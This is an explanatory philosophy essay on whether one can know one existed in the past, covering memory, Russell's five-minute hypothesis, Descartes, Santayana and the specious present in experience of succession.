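# Can one know one has existed in time? Memory, the external world and the size of a simulated world

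## What it would mean to have existed in time

Scepticism about the past is the view that nobody knows, or has good reason to believe, what happened before the present moment. Its strongest form adds that nobody knows there was anything before it. Hardly any philosopher holds the view, but it is of interest because the argument for it starts from premises that seem acceptable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Skepticism* describes philosophical scepticism in general as the conclusion of a paradoxical argument of this kind, and distinguishes it from the stubbornness of a person who rejects what other people believe. The subject belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. In recent decades it has also come up in physics, in work on brains that might form by chance, and in discussions of whether the world could be a computer simulation.

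Ruth wakes on Tuesday and recalls Monday: lunch with her brother, a missed bus, a walk home in the rain. If someone asks how she knows this happened, she will say that she was there. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* points out, having seen something in the past does not by itself explain how one knows it now. Something has to connect the two, and it seems to be memory. Ruth has her recollection of the day, damp shoes by the door, a receipt in her coat and a message from her brother. Everything she can look at or call to mind exists on Tuesday, and none of it is Monday itself. Shoes get damp in other ways, a till can print the wrong date, and her brother's message reports what he seems to remember.

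### Four claims in one question

Whether Monday happened looks like a single question. It runs together four claims, all of which Ruth would make without a second thought:

- I existed before now.
- The particular events I remember happened.
- Time passes.
- The world is as large and as old as I take it to be.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Ruth may be right that she existed on Monday but wrong about what she did, if she spent the day in bed with a fever and dreamt the lunch. Or the lunch, the bus and the rain may all have taken place although time does not pass. Philosophers use "the passage of time" to mean a supposed movement of the present from earlier to later times, in addition to the fact that some events come before others. Some of them deny that there is any such movement. On their view, the lunch precedes the walk home much as one frame of a film precedes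 the next on the reel. Ruth could then be right about every event and still be wrong to think that the present has moved from Monday to Tuesday.

Suppose a girl's family brings her up in a closed valley on stories of oceans and great cities, but nothing exists beyond the ridge. Time passes for her, if it passes for anyone, and she remembers her childhood accurately, but she is wrong about the size of her world, which is only a few miles wide. People could also make the opposite mistake and be right about the world's age but wrong about how long they have existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, discussing Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, mentions a variant in which the world is as old as it seems and only its inhabitants are new.

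Whether Ruth existed in the past is not completely separate from whether the events she remembers happened. If she ate lunch on Monday, then she existed on Monday. Doubting that she existed in the past therefore means doubting every past event she remembers taking part in. But if she found that she had only imagined the lunch, she would not conclude that she began to exist after Monday.

### Apparent and genuine memory

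An apparent memory is a present state in which one seems to remember something, whether or not it happened. A genuine memory is an apparent memory that is accurate and results in the right way from the remembered event. Ruth's apparent memory of leaving her keys on the dresser is genuine if she did leave them there and that is why she seems to remember it. If the keys were in her coat all along, her memory is merely apparent.

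C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended the clause about causes in 1966, arguing that accuracy alone isn't enough for memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) retells two of their cases. In the first, a person lives through an event, forgets it entirely, and later receives an implanted "memory" that happens to match it exactly. The implant is accurate, but the event played no part in producing it. In the second, the person describes the event to a friend, forgets it, hears the story back from the friend, forgets hearing it, and then seems to remember the event. Here the event is one of the causes of the apparent memory, but it causes it in the wrong way, through the friend's retelling. Martin and Deutscher thought that remembering also requires a memory trace, a stored representation that lasts from the experience to the recollection and helps to produce it.

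Most philosophers of memory now accept some requirement of this kind. Kourken Michaelian, who treats remembering as a reliable form of imagining the past, does not. The dispute matters less to the sceptical problem than it might, because on either account the rememberer cannot directly observe what makes a memory genuine. Ruth can attend to how vivid the rain seems, but she must draw on further recollections to check what caused it to seem that way or how often her recollections turn out right.

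Philosophers also distinguish memory of events from memory of facts. Ruth remembers eating the lunch, which is an event, and she remembers that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, which is a fact. Remembered facts can be about one's own past. A man may remember that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents told him later, and everyone knows about their own birth in this way. So a person's memories of events cover only a small part of the past she believes in. For anything before her childhood, such as the age of the Earth, she has only facts she learned and records she can consult now.

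### Knowledge, justification and credence

Philosophers generally take knowledge to require a true belief, a justification for it, and a non-accidental connection between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last requirement with an observer who sees someone in a postal uniform coming down the street and concludes that the mail will arrive soon. The person in uniform is trying on a Halloween costume, but the real postal worker is just around the corner. The observer's belief is justified but true only by coincidence, so the observer does not know that the mail will arrive soon.

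Justification is weaker than knowledge. A traveller who relies on a printed timetable has a justified belief about when the train leaves, even if the railway changed the times overnight. If a sceptic attacks only knowledge, one can therefore admit to not knowing that Monday happened and still maintain that it is reasonable to believe it did. The more serious sceptic attacks justification as well.

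Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists hold that it depends only on a person's mental life. Externalists hold that other things count too, such as whether the person's memory tends to get things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that illustrates the difference, though Matthew Frise devised it for another purpose. Ric has an ordinary stock of beliefs, many of them justified. A demon then creates Vic, who is Ric's exact mental twin but has never existed before. Internalists have to say that Vic is as justified as Ric at that moment, so Ric's justification, however good, does not show him that he is not in Vic's position. Externalists can say that Ric is justified and Vic is not, but then Ric's justification rests on a fact about his memory that he cannot independently check. This gives little help to anyone who wants to know which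 of the two she is.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Ruth may have a credence of 0.95 that she locked the front door, and lower it to 0.8 when she recalls that she was wrong about this last week. A person who cannot rule out a strange hypothesis about the past may still give it a very low credence, but she then has to explain where that number comes from, a question that is easy to miss when we speak only of knowledge.

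### Sceptical hypotheses

A sceptical hypothesis describes a world in which everything seems the same to us but most of our beliefs of some kind are false. A small, everyday example is that the person Ruth waved to this morning was her neighbour's identical twin. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* calls such hypotheses piecemeal because each targets a particular claim. It contrasts them with wholesale hypotheses, which target nearly everything one believes about the external world. Ruth could expose the twin by crossing the road, but wholesale hypotheses are, by the definition in the Rebus Community's *Skepticism*, compatible with all possible evidence.

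The best-known modern example is the brain in a vat, a bodiless brain fed signals that give it experiences like ours. A virtual-reality headset has a similar but weaker effect when its wearer steps back from a cliff that is not there. The vat does this for every sense, and the brain has no headset to take off. Such a brain may still have a long history. If it has floated in its vat for thirty years, it is wrong about the room it seems to see but right that it existed yesterday. To cast doubt on the past as well, Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, has to add that the brain's makers can keep it for only one minute and stock it with false apparent memories.

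Such hypotheses draw their force from evidential neutrality: evidence is neutral between two hypotheses when both make it equally likely. A wet pavement is neutral between a shower and a street-cleaning lorry if either would certainly have wetted it. In terms of credence, for hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

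The left side compares the two hypotheses after the evidence has come in, and the last fraction compares them before. If the evidence is neutral, the middle fraction equals 1 and the comparison does not change. If Ruth thought a shower four times as likely as a lorry before she looked out of the window, she should still think so afterwards. Neutral evidence therefore does not make two hypotheses equally credible. Rinard notes that neutrality settles only how much support the evidence adds. A sceptic needs a separate reason to think that the ordinary story was no more credible than the sceptical one to begin with.

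The sceptic also needs the closure principle, to get from one sweeping doubt to many ordinary ones. On this principle, someone who knows that P entails Q, but lacks knowledge or justification for Q, lacks it for P too. Suppose Ruth left her car in the street overnight. If she does not know that nobody has towed it, and she knows that a towed car is no longer in the street, then she does not know that it is in the street. The same principle also allows people to gain knowledge by inference. A professor who counts twelve colleagues at a meeting, and infers that the required ten are present, knows that they are.

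If closure holds, Ruth cannot know that she finished breakfast an hour ago unless she can know that there was a past, because the first entails the second. Fred Dretske thought closure fails for inferences of this kind. In his best-known case, a visitor to a zoo knows by looking that an animal is a zebra. Its being a zebra entails that it is not a mule in disguise, but its looks are no evidence against a disguise, since a well-painted mule would look the same. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but not that it isn't a disguised mule. Alspector-Kelly reports that he likewise held that nobody can learn "the past is real" by inference from "I finished breakfast". This view requires accepting sentences such as "I know that I finished breakfast, but I don't know that there has ever been a past", and most philosophers would rather keep the principle. They have even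 more reason to keep it for justification, where, as Rinard notes, denying it is both rarer and much less plausible.

### Descartes and the present moment

The doubt is much older than this vocabulary. In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes resolves to withhold assent from whatever he can find a reason to doubt. By the end of the First Meditation, he supposes that a supremely powerful evil spirit is doing all it can to deceive him, so that the sky, the earth and his own hands are illusions. At the start of the Second, he extends the doubt to the past and supposes that "none of those things represented by my deceitful memory has ever existed". The belief that survives is that he exists. If the spirit deceives him, he must exist to be deceived, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it. But he is certain of this only for as long as he is thinking, since if he stopped he might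 cease to exist.

Before he reaches his final version, Descartes writes something that seems to be about the past: "certainly I did exist, if I convinced myself of something". The conditional is safe, because whoever convinces himself of something exists while he does it. But to conclude that he did exist, Descartes needs the premise that he did convince himself, a little earlier, that there was no world. His final version is in the present tense, and it has to be, because that premise comes from the memory he has just called deceitful.

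This is why the argument does not settle whether one existed in the past. The thinking that goes on now implies only that a thinker exists now. To conclude "I existed earlier", one must add either that the thinking began earlier, a claim that relies on memory, or that nothing can exist now without having existed before.

The Third Meditation removes the second of these additions. Descartes writes there that a lifetime divides into innumerable parts, none of which depends on the rest. It does not follow from his having existed not long ago that he exists now, "unless some cause, so to speak, creates me again at this moment". He holds that keeping a thing in existence for a moment takes the same power as creating it from the start. He uses this in a proof of God, arguing that he finds no such power in himself and so must depend on something else. His argument runs from the past to the present,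 but the premise works equally well in reverse. If no part of a life depends on any other, existing now does not require having existed before. And if conserving and creating are the same act, a forty-year-old mind and a mind with the same thoughts in its first instant owe their present existence to the same kind of cause.

A critic may reject the premise. Thinking the words "I am, I exist" takes perhaps a second, and if thoughts by their nature take time, no thinker can exist for only an instant. This would show that the thinker has existed for about a second, but not that they existed on Monday. Descartes himself recovers his knowledge of the world by arguing that God is perfect, and therefore no deceiver, and would not have given him a faculty of judgement that goes wrong when he uses it correctly. The proof has many steps, and partway through it he remarks that when his attention wavers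 he does not so easily remember why one of them holds.

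## Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago

Descartes imagined a powerful deceiver in order to doubt his memory, but Bertrand Russell's argument about memory does not need one. In a lecture in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell wrote that it is logically possible for the world to have begun five minutes ago, "exactly as it then was", complete with people who seem to remember a past that never happened. If so, Ruth did not have lunch with her brother on Monday, because there was no Monday. Her damp shoes, the receipt and her memory of the rain all came into existence together a few minutes ago.

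The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Everything that makes up a memory-belief happens when the person remembers, not at the time the belief is about.
2. There is no logically necessary connection between events at different times.
3. So a memory-belief could be exactly as it is even if the event had never happened, or if there had been no past at all.
4. So nothing that happens now or in the future can disprove the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago.

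The second premise is about logic, not physics. A glass that falls on a stone floor will break, but we can suppose without contradiction that it stays whole. The premise is true only if we describe each event without mentioning the other. A hollow in wet sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, so "this is a footprint" entails something about the past. But the same hollow could be there without a foot having made it. In the same way, Ruth could have an apparent memory of lunch even if there had been no lunch. Russell can agree that a genuine memory of lunch requires a lunch, but he denies that anything in Ruth's present state guarantees that her memory is genuine.

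"Disprove" also has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary use. A photograph can disprove a suspect's alibi in court, even though it is logically possible that the photograph exists and the alibi is true. Russell concludes that present evidence never contradicts a young world, which does not imply that a young world is as likely as an old one.

Russell used the hypothesis to work out what happens when we remember, not to persuade anyone that the past was unreal. He called it "logically tenable, but uninteresting", like all sceptical hypotheses. If a memory-belief could be the same without any past, then an account of what it consists of need mention only present things. A mental image alone is not a memory, because having an image does not suggest that anything happened earlier. Ruth can picture a wet street without taking it to be the street as it was on Monday. Baldwin (2001) explains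 in *Russell on Memory* that Russell thought remembering also involves a belief, which he took to be a special feeling that the image is about the past.

In the same lecture Russell points out that behaviourists, psychologists who wanted to study only behaviour, have to trust memory too. To call something a habit is to say that similar things happened at different times, and a behaviourist can know that there have been other times only by relying on memory.

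### Gosse's created world

In 1857, the naturalist Philip Henry Gosse had described a world with a false past in his book *Omphalos*, the Greek word for navel. Geologists had by then collected much evidence that the Earth was far older than a literal reading of Genesis allows, but Gosse argued that the evidence was compatible with that reading. In his view, God could not have made a working world without making signs of an earlier history, such as canyons, growth rings in the first trees and a navel on Adam. Starting with something younger would not have avoided this, since even an acorn is a sign of an earlier oak. Gosse thought that fossils were among these signs, so nobody could use them to work out the Earth's age.

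Theologians complained that this made God a liar, and scientists complained that no observation could test it.

Gosse wanted his readers to believe that the world was recent, so he had to give them a reason to prefer that view to the geologists'. He relied on scripture, because on his account the rocks would look the same either way. Russell needed only a consistent story. Gosse's version also casts much less doubt on memory. Thousands of years of real history follow the creation, so a person living in 1857 could remember her childhood. In Russell's version, the world begins later than almost everything that anyone remembers.

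### Russell's earlier theory of memory

Russell had once rejected the first premise of his argument. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he held that memory is a form of acquaintance, his term for being directly aware of a thing rather than knowing it through a description. A person looking at a red patch is acquainted with its colour. Russell thought that a person who remembers the taste of this morning's coffee is likewise acquainted with that taste, and recognises it as past. He believed that without memory of this kind we could not understand the word "past", any more than someone blind from birth could understand the word "light".

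As Baldwin points out, this theory blocks the sceptical argument at its first step. If remembering is a direct relation to a past event, the event is part of the memory, and that part is not happening now. Ruth's memory of Monday's lunch could not exist unless the lunch had taken place, so the world would have to be at least as old as the lunch.

Russell knew that memory makes mistakes, and gave the example of George IV, who "remembered" fighting at Waterloo although he had not fought there. Russell thought the king was acquainted with something else, such as his own stories about the battle, and had wrongly associated it with the battle. He also held that some memories are more certain than others. It would be preposterous to doubt a flash of lightning one remembers from half a minute ago, but some memories from earlier in the day are much less certain. Baldwin thinks this early theory gives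 us good enough reason to reject the five-minute hypothesis, since Russell did not then require knowledge to be free of all doubt.

The sceptic can use the case of George IV in reply. If Ruth is acquainted with Monday, the world is more than five minutes old. But to rely on this, she would have to know that she is acquainted with Monday and has not, like the king, mistaken something else for acquaintance. If the world had begun five minutes ago, everybody would be making the king's mistake about nearly everything they seemed to remember.

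Russell had narrowed the theory by 1913, in a manuscript he never published. He held that acquaintance with the past cannot go wrong, but suggested that it may reach back only about thirty seconds. We know about anything earlier through images, which can mislead us. *Russell's Two Theories of Memory* (Apostolova 2018) gives the example of a clear image of a dead grandfather with a thick silver moustache, when it was the grandfather's brother who had the moustache. This version of the theory is of little use against the five-minute hypothesis. Baldwin notes that it would let Russell rule out a world that began thirty seconds ago, but not one that began earlier.

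It was also unclear how anyone could be acquainted with a past thing, since to be acquainted with something is to have it present to the mind, and a past thing is no longer present. According to Apostolova, Russell replied that "present" has two senses, so a thing can be before the mind without existing at the same time as the act of remembering it. By 1921 he had given up the theory. He no longer believed in a self that could be acquainted with things, and he mocked the idea of direct knowledge as a "mystic union of knower and known". He had also adopted neutral monism, the view that minds and physical things are made of the same basic items, which are in themselves neither mental nor physical. Acquaintance had depended on a deep division between what is in the mind and what the mind is about, and neutral monism denies that division.

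These reasons concern the nature of the mind, and a philosopher who finds them unconvincing can still reject the first premise. Baldwin suggests a more modest form of the early theory. In this version, Ruth's memory presents the taste of the coffee itself to her, so she does not infer it from a present image, but the memory is still a present state that could exist without the taste. This is easier to believe than the original theory, but it accepts Russell's first premise and so does not block his argument.

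### Whether the hypothesis makes sense

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, argued in work published in 1963 that the hypothesis is not even logically tenable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* describes one of his arguments, which is that a community whose past-tense statements were all false would not have mastered such statements. In an example from the encyclopedia, a man called Elmer sincerely uses "rabbits" for toasters, clouds and orange things. He is not talking about rabbits, so it would be a mistake to conclude that he has many false beliefs about them. In the same way, people whose statements about the past were always false would not be talking about the past.

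Russell's world passes this test. Its people have had five minutes to do things, and one of them can truly say "I put the kettle on a minute ago". To rule this world out, Malcolm needs the stronger premise that *most* of a competent speaker's past-tense statements are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this version to him and to Sydney Shoemaker. But it is hard to see why competence should require so much. If the people in the young world go on speaking exactly as they do now, then after enough years most of what they say about the past will be true. It would be strange to conclude that they had learned to use the past tense in the meantime, when their use of it had not changed.

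A sceptic can also ask how we know that we can use the past tense competently, since our evidence is that we remember using it correctly. This reply is risky, because a sceptic who doubts that we can talk about the past will have trouble stating the five-minute hypothesis.

Baldwin finds a related argument in Russell's own 1921 book, where Russell held that what an image means depends on its causes and effects. Baldwin argues that if there had been no past, the images in our apparent memories would have no meaning. He thinks we are entitled to assume that they do mean something, because a sceptic who denies it cannot make the doubt intelligible, and he concludes that there was a past. The argument works best against the hypothesis that the world is in its first instant. A world that has lasted five minutes has had time for some causes, and Russell's theory counts effects as well. An image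 of rain can make Ruth reach for her umbrella whether or not any rain produced it. A stricter theory of meaning might exclude the five-minute world too, but Malcolm and Baldwin would have to defend that theory first.

Malcolm's other argument is that apparent memories are verified when they agree with one another and with the records, and that it is then unintelligible to add that the past they describe may never have existed. For example, the older residents of a village might all seem to remember a flood, and their memories might match a waterline on the church wall and a newspaper report from that week of boats in the high street.

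James Cornman objected to Malcolm's arguments and maintained that Russell had described a real possibility. Naylor (1966), in *On remembering an unreal past*, examined both sides and concluded that three claims cannot all be true together:

- People have apparent memories of certain events.
- There are records of those events.
- The events did not happen.

Naylor argued that any one of these is logically incompatible with the other two taken together. Cornman (1966) replied within the year in *More on mistaken memory* that Naylor had failed to defend Malcolm against his objections.

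Whether the claims contradict each other depends largely on what "record" means. If nothing counts as a record of a flood unless there was a flood, the second claim contradicts the third even without the first. But then the sceptic will say that the village has no records, only a stain on a wall and some printed paper. If "record" means something that looks like a record, the contradiction is no longer obvious, because hoaxers could paint the line on the wall and print the newspaper, and a hypnotist could give the residents false memories.

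Naylor's side can answer that a hoax leaves traces, such as paint of the wrong age, whereas the five-minute hypothesis is designed so that there are none. Malcolm and Naylor need the premise that if all the present evidence indicates that something happened, and no further evidence could ever count against it, it follows logically that it happened. That amounts to denying Russell's second premise, because it logically connects today's memories and records with an earlier flood. Cornman's side needs the opposite premise, that two worlds can have different pasts even if nobody living in them could ever discover the difference.

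Cornman's side seems to have the stronger argument. Malcolm's premise proves too much, as his work on dreaming shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought it made no sense to speak of misremembering a dream, partly because nobody can check a dream except by asking the dreamer. Most people would say that they sometimes misremember their dreams. We can also easily describe someone who could tell a young world from an old one. An engineer who started a simulation with its inhabitants' memories already in place would know that they had no childhoods, even if the inhabitants could never find out. Russell's hypothesis covers the whole world, so nobody is outside it, but removing the engineer does not make the story contradictory.

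### Logical possibility and reasons for doubt

Later critics have mostly moved on from the question of whether the hypothesis is consistent. Acock (1983), in *The Age of the Universe*, used alternatives to the hypothesis to argue that the three most widely accepted solutions to Russell's problem all fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest alternative, a world that began six minutes ago. An argument that relies on some peculiarity of the five-minute version does not rule out this one, and there are endlessly many others. Smith and Ward (1984), in *Are we Only Five Minutes Old?*, replied to Acock that Russell's hypothesis is defective as an explanation of the age of the universe. They may well be right, but that would not make the hypothesis logically impossible.

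Another objection is that the hypothesis undermines itself if thinking it through takes more than five minutes, since anyone who accepted it would have to admit that they had not had enough time to do so. Sorensen (2024), in *Time traveler confirms five minute hypothesis!*, replies that a reasoner needs personal time, roughly the time that passes on the reasoner's own wristwatch. A time traveller who kept looping back through the same five minutes could think for an hour. Here too, the dispute is over whether anyone could reasonably accept the hypothesis, which could be true even if nobody could reasonably accept it.

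If Russell's hypothesis is possible, Ruth's evidence does not logically guarantee that Monday happened. Unless knowledge requires such a guarantee, she can still know that it did. If knowledge did require one, nobody could learn the time by looking at a clock. The possibility also doesn't show that she should be less confident. It is logically possible that every coin anyone tosses this year will land heads, but nobody should expect it. *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* quotes Russell making a similar point about the idea that life is a dream: it is not logically impossible, but there is no reason to suppose that it is true.

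Ruth would have the same present evidence whether the world began five minutes ago or had an ordinary past, so that evidence does not favour either hypothesis. Her confidence that Monday happened therefore depends on how credible each hypothesis was to begin with, which logic does not settle. She cannot defend that confidence just by pointing to the lack of evidence for a five-minute-old world, because the five-minute hypothesis implies that there would be none.

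## How much time a single present experience contains

Russell's hypothesis leaves everyone with five minutes of real past. A sceptic can shorten this to one minute, one second or nothing at all without contradiction. Suppose Ruth is listening to the radio on Tuesday evening and stops relying on memory altogether, including her memories of Monday's lunch, that morning's breakfast and the song that seems to have ended a minute ago. She is still hearing something. Whether this shows that she has existed for any length of time depends on whether hearing takes time.

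### Santayana's solipsism of the present moment

Solipsism is the view that one can be sure of nothing except one's own mind. The philosopher George Santayana argued in *Scepticism and Animal Faith* (1923) that most solipsists stop doubting too early. A typical solipsist stops believing in tables and other people but still believes his own life story. Santayana thought this belief was unjustified, because the solipsist knows the story only from memory and, having rejected the physical world, has no letters or witnesses to check it against. When he examines his past, he finds only a picture in his mind now, and he has no reason to think that he "had lived through previous moments at all". Consistent doubt leaves only what he is experiencing now. Santayana called this position "solipsism of the present moment" and thought every other kind of solipsism "logically contemptible".

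One might object that the position contradicts itself, because a "present moment" has to be one moment among others. Santayana replied that "present moment" is an outsider's description of the sceptic's situation. Someone who attends to the scene in front of her and asserts nothing about other moments does not contradict herself. He suspected that many animals live like this all the time.

The experience of change seems to be a stronger objection. If Ruth hears one note give way to another, surely something was different a moment ago. Santayana answered that "specious change is not actual change", where "specious" means apparent. Either Ruth is still aware of the earlier note, in which case it is part of what she is experiencing now, or she is not, in which case it gives her no evidence. He compared this with finding the Old Testament before the New in a bound Bible. If the Old Testament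 really is older, it once existed alone, when nobody could have called it "old", but its place in the volume does not prove that there was such a time. For all Ruth can tell, her experience of change "might be the only fact in the universe, and perfectly changeless".

Santayana did not believe this himself. As Seiple points out, extreme scepticism was a tool for him. He used it to argue that all belief in facts depends on "animal faith", the instinctive trust in a wider world that creatures need in order to act. But his argument about change assumes that if Ruth is aware of two notes together, she must be aware of both at a single moment, and one can assess that premise separately.

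### Hearing one note follow another

When the radio plays a C and, very soon afterwards, a D, Ruth hears the D follow the C. She doesn't have to infer it, as she does when she finds the milk on the table and works out that someone has moved it. Hearing the D follow the C is also more than having one experience and then another. James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) illustrates the difference with an example from Barry Dainton. Five people face a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for an instant. Between them they have a succession of experiences, but none of them sees the ball move.

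James concluded that we experience the present as having some length. He called it "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", and borrowed the name "specious present" from a little-known writer, E. R. Clay. Andersen's *The Development of the ‘Specious Present’ and James’ Views on Temporal Experience* contrasts the specious present, the short stretch of time that we seem to experience as present all at once, with the present on a timeline, which is a single point between past and future.

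James thought that a single present experience could last as long as twelve seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* explains that this is implausible because he took the figure from experiments that test short-term memory, in which people heard a rapid series of sounds and tried to recognise it when it came again. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Vittorio Benussi put the figure at 0.75 seconds. Among recent philosophers, Galen Strawson suggests about 0.3 seconds, Dainton half a second or less, and Michael Lockwood a second to a second and a half. Anyone can make a rough check by clapping three times, a second apart, and asking whether the first clap is still part of what they hear at the third.

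There is also a lower limit, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* describes as a "fusion threshold", the shortest gap at which people can tell that two stimuli are not simultaneous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this gap at roughly 30 milliseconds for very brief stimuli, although it varies between the senses. If the C and the D were closer together than this, Ruth would not hear one follow the other.

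### Two models of the experience

Philosophers who agree that we hear successions disagree about what such an experience consists of. On the **extensional model**, an experience of succession is extended in time and has shorter experiences as its parts. Ruth's experience begins with her hearing the C and ends with her hearing the D, and both parts belong to one experience although they happen at different times. The German psychologist William Stern defended this idea in 1897 and rejected as a "dogma" the claim that only simultaneous things can belong together in consciousness. Santayana's argument about change depends on this claim, because he assumes that whatever Ruth still hears of the earlier note must exist together with the later one.

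On the **retentional model**, an experience of succession is a momentary state that represents a stretch of time. The best-known version is Edmund Husserl's. When the D sounds, Ruth has, all at once, an impression of the D, a "retention" that presents the C as just past, and an expectation of what comes next. Defenders often point out that a representation need not resemble what it represents. A newspaper can report a two-hour football match in one line of print, and the whole line is on the page at once.

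Some philosophers hold a view close to the retentional one but allow for the time that brain processes take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, these "atomists" think an experience of succession lasts for a short time. Unlike extensionalists, they think it is not made up of shorter experiences and need not last as long as the succession it represents.

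### From a heard succession to an earlier existence

If the extensional model is correct, Ruth has an argument that she existed earlier:

1. Ruth hears a D follow a C.
2. Hearing one note follow another is an experience with an earlier part and a later part.
3. Nobody has an experience without existing for the whole of it.
4. So Ruth already existed before the later part of her experience began.

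The argument reaches a conclusion about the past without any premise about memory. This goes further than Descartes's "I am, I exist", which established only that a thinker exists now. Santayana would question the third premise, since he thought that the word "I" introduces a lasting person whom the experience does not contain. Without that premise, the argument still shows that the experience began earlier, and therefore that the world is not in its first instant.

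On the retentional model the second premise is false. If a momentary state is enough for an experience of succession, a being that existed for a single instant, in exactly the state Ruth is in when the D sounds, would have the same experience as Ruth. It would seem to hear a C giving way to a D, although there was no C and the being had not existed earlier to hear one. On the extensional model the being could not hear a succession, because its experience would have no earlier part. On the atomist view it would have to exist for a little longer than an instant to have Ruth's experience, but perhaps not for as long as the two notes seem to take.

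Ian Phillips's reading of Husserl complicates this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Phillips takes Husserl's retentions to depend on a real connection with an earlier experience, so a being with no past could not have them. If he is right, Husserl's theory also implies that anyone who hears a succession existed earlier. But philosophers who treat retentions as ordinary representations think a state can play the same role without such a connection.

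The argument proves less about a person who seems to be finishing a sentence. Suppose Ruth is saying the last word of "I left my umbrella on the bus this morning". At two or three words a second, the whole sentence takes about three or four seconds. If the specious present lasts half a second, it contains "morning" and perhaps the end of "this". Even on the extensional model, Ruth can conclude only that she existed when she began the last word or so. A person who came into existence just after "bus" could finish the sentence with the same experience.

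The fact that the sentence makes sense to Ruth does not show that she said the beginning of it. James imagined speakers who are aware only of the word they are saying but still make appropriate speeches, because whatever produces the words produces them in the right order. He doubted that such people could manage a complicated practical life, but thought them conceivable. The mechanism that produces their words could also start halfway through a sentence. Ruth understands how her sentence began because of information she has now, and someone who had never said the beginning could have the same information.

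Nor can Ruth work backwards from one specious present to another. In a 1915 article, Russell suggested that neighbouring specious presents overlap. If three notes A, B and C follow quickly, a listener may hear A and B together, and then B and C together, hearing B only once. But Russell also noted that A and C do not belong to the same specious present. When C sounds, the listener no longer hears A but remembers it. Ruth therefore can't use the overlaps to go from C back to B, from B back to A, and eventually back to breakfast. Her experience may have gone on without a break since she woke up, but to know that B followed A she has to rely on the memory she set aside.

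### Arguments for each model

The extensional model fits the way we ordinarily describe experience. When a traffic light changes, we assume we see red before we see green. The model also explains why we hear each note only once. John Foster considered someone listening to a scale who can take in three notes at a time. The listener hears do, re and mi in one experience and re, mi and fa in the next, so it seems they should hear re twice. If experiences last through time and overlap, both can contain the same single hearing of re. Retentionalists can answer that the second experience presents re as further in the past, which is not the same as hearing it again.

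An advantage of the retentional model is its simple account of why the C and the D belong together: Ruth is aware of both at once. Extensionalists need some other relation to join experiences that happen at different times. Dainton calls it "co-consciousness" and thinks it has no further explanation. Simon Prosser finds this mysterious, and says he cannot tell what it would be like for two of his experiences to be related in this way, rather than for him merely to retain the earlier one in short-term memory. Extensionalism is also hard to defend if only the present moment is real, since an experience could hardly have a part that no longer exists.

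Geoff Lee, an atomist, argues that Ruth's brain must still hold a trace of the C when the D sounds if information about the C is to affect what she thinks or does then. This is plausible as an account of how the brain uses information, but it does not follow that the trace alone produces the experience of succession. Lee's critics point to theories on which brain processes that extend over time produce it.

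Some evidence comes from an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit, which Geldard and Sherrick described in 1972. They gave people five quick taps at the wrist, five further up the arm and five at the elbow. People felt the taps evenly spaced from the wrist to the elbow, as if a small animal were hopping up the arm, rather than in three clusters. The second tap therefore seemed to be beyond the wrist, although nothing had yet touched the arm there.

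Rick Grush explains this with a version of the retentional model. The person first feels the second tap at the wrist. When the later taps arrive, the brain revises its estimate of the whole sequence, and the person then experiences the second tap as having been further up the arm. On this account, an experience of succession can misrepresent what the person felt a fraction of a second earlier. Dainton replies that the brain may wait for the later taps before producing any experience, so that the person experiences only one version of events. Grush objects that our senses would then always have to run late. The experiment does not decide between the two explanations, because both predict that people will report evenly spaced taps.

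### What introspection can show

Ruth could not use most of this evidence, because experiments on other people's arms belong to the past that she has agreed to set aside. She has to find out which model is true by attending only to her present experience.

Phillips, in *Perceiving Temporal Properties* (2008), thinks that introspection supports the view that experience unfolds in time. His example is a passage of clarinet music with a trill, a rapid climb of seventeen notes and a long final note. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument, the first premise is that our experiences cannot systematically seem, on reflection, to have an order in time that they lack. The second is that we can judge the order of our experiences by reflection only from the apparent order of the things experienced. A listener who hears a C as coming before a D therefore judges that she heard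 the C first, and she cannot be systematically wrong about this.

A retentionalist will reject one of these premises. Michael Tye holds that when we attend to an experience, we find only the things it represents. Ruth would then notice two notes, one after the other, and nothing about how long her hearing of them lasted. Philippe Chuard goes further and denies that we experience succession at all. He thinks a rapid series of motionless "snapshots", together with memories of earlier ones, would seem just like an experience of succession to the person having them. His view has to explain away much of what people say about their experience, but pointing out that we *seem* to hear notes follow one another doesn't refute it, because he agrees that we seem to.

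The objection from introspection seems partly right, in that how the experience seems does not settle whether it takes time. If the instantaneous being could have Ruth's experience, it would find Phillips's premises as convincing as she does. The two models differ on whether it could have that experience.

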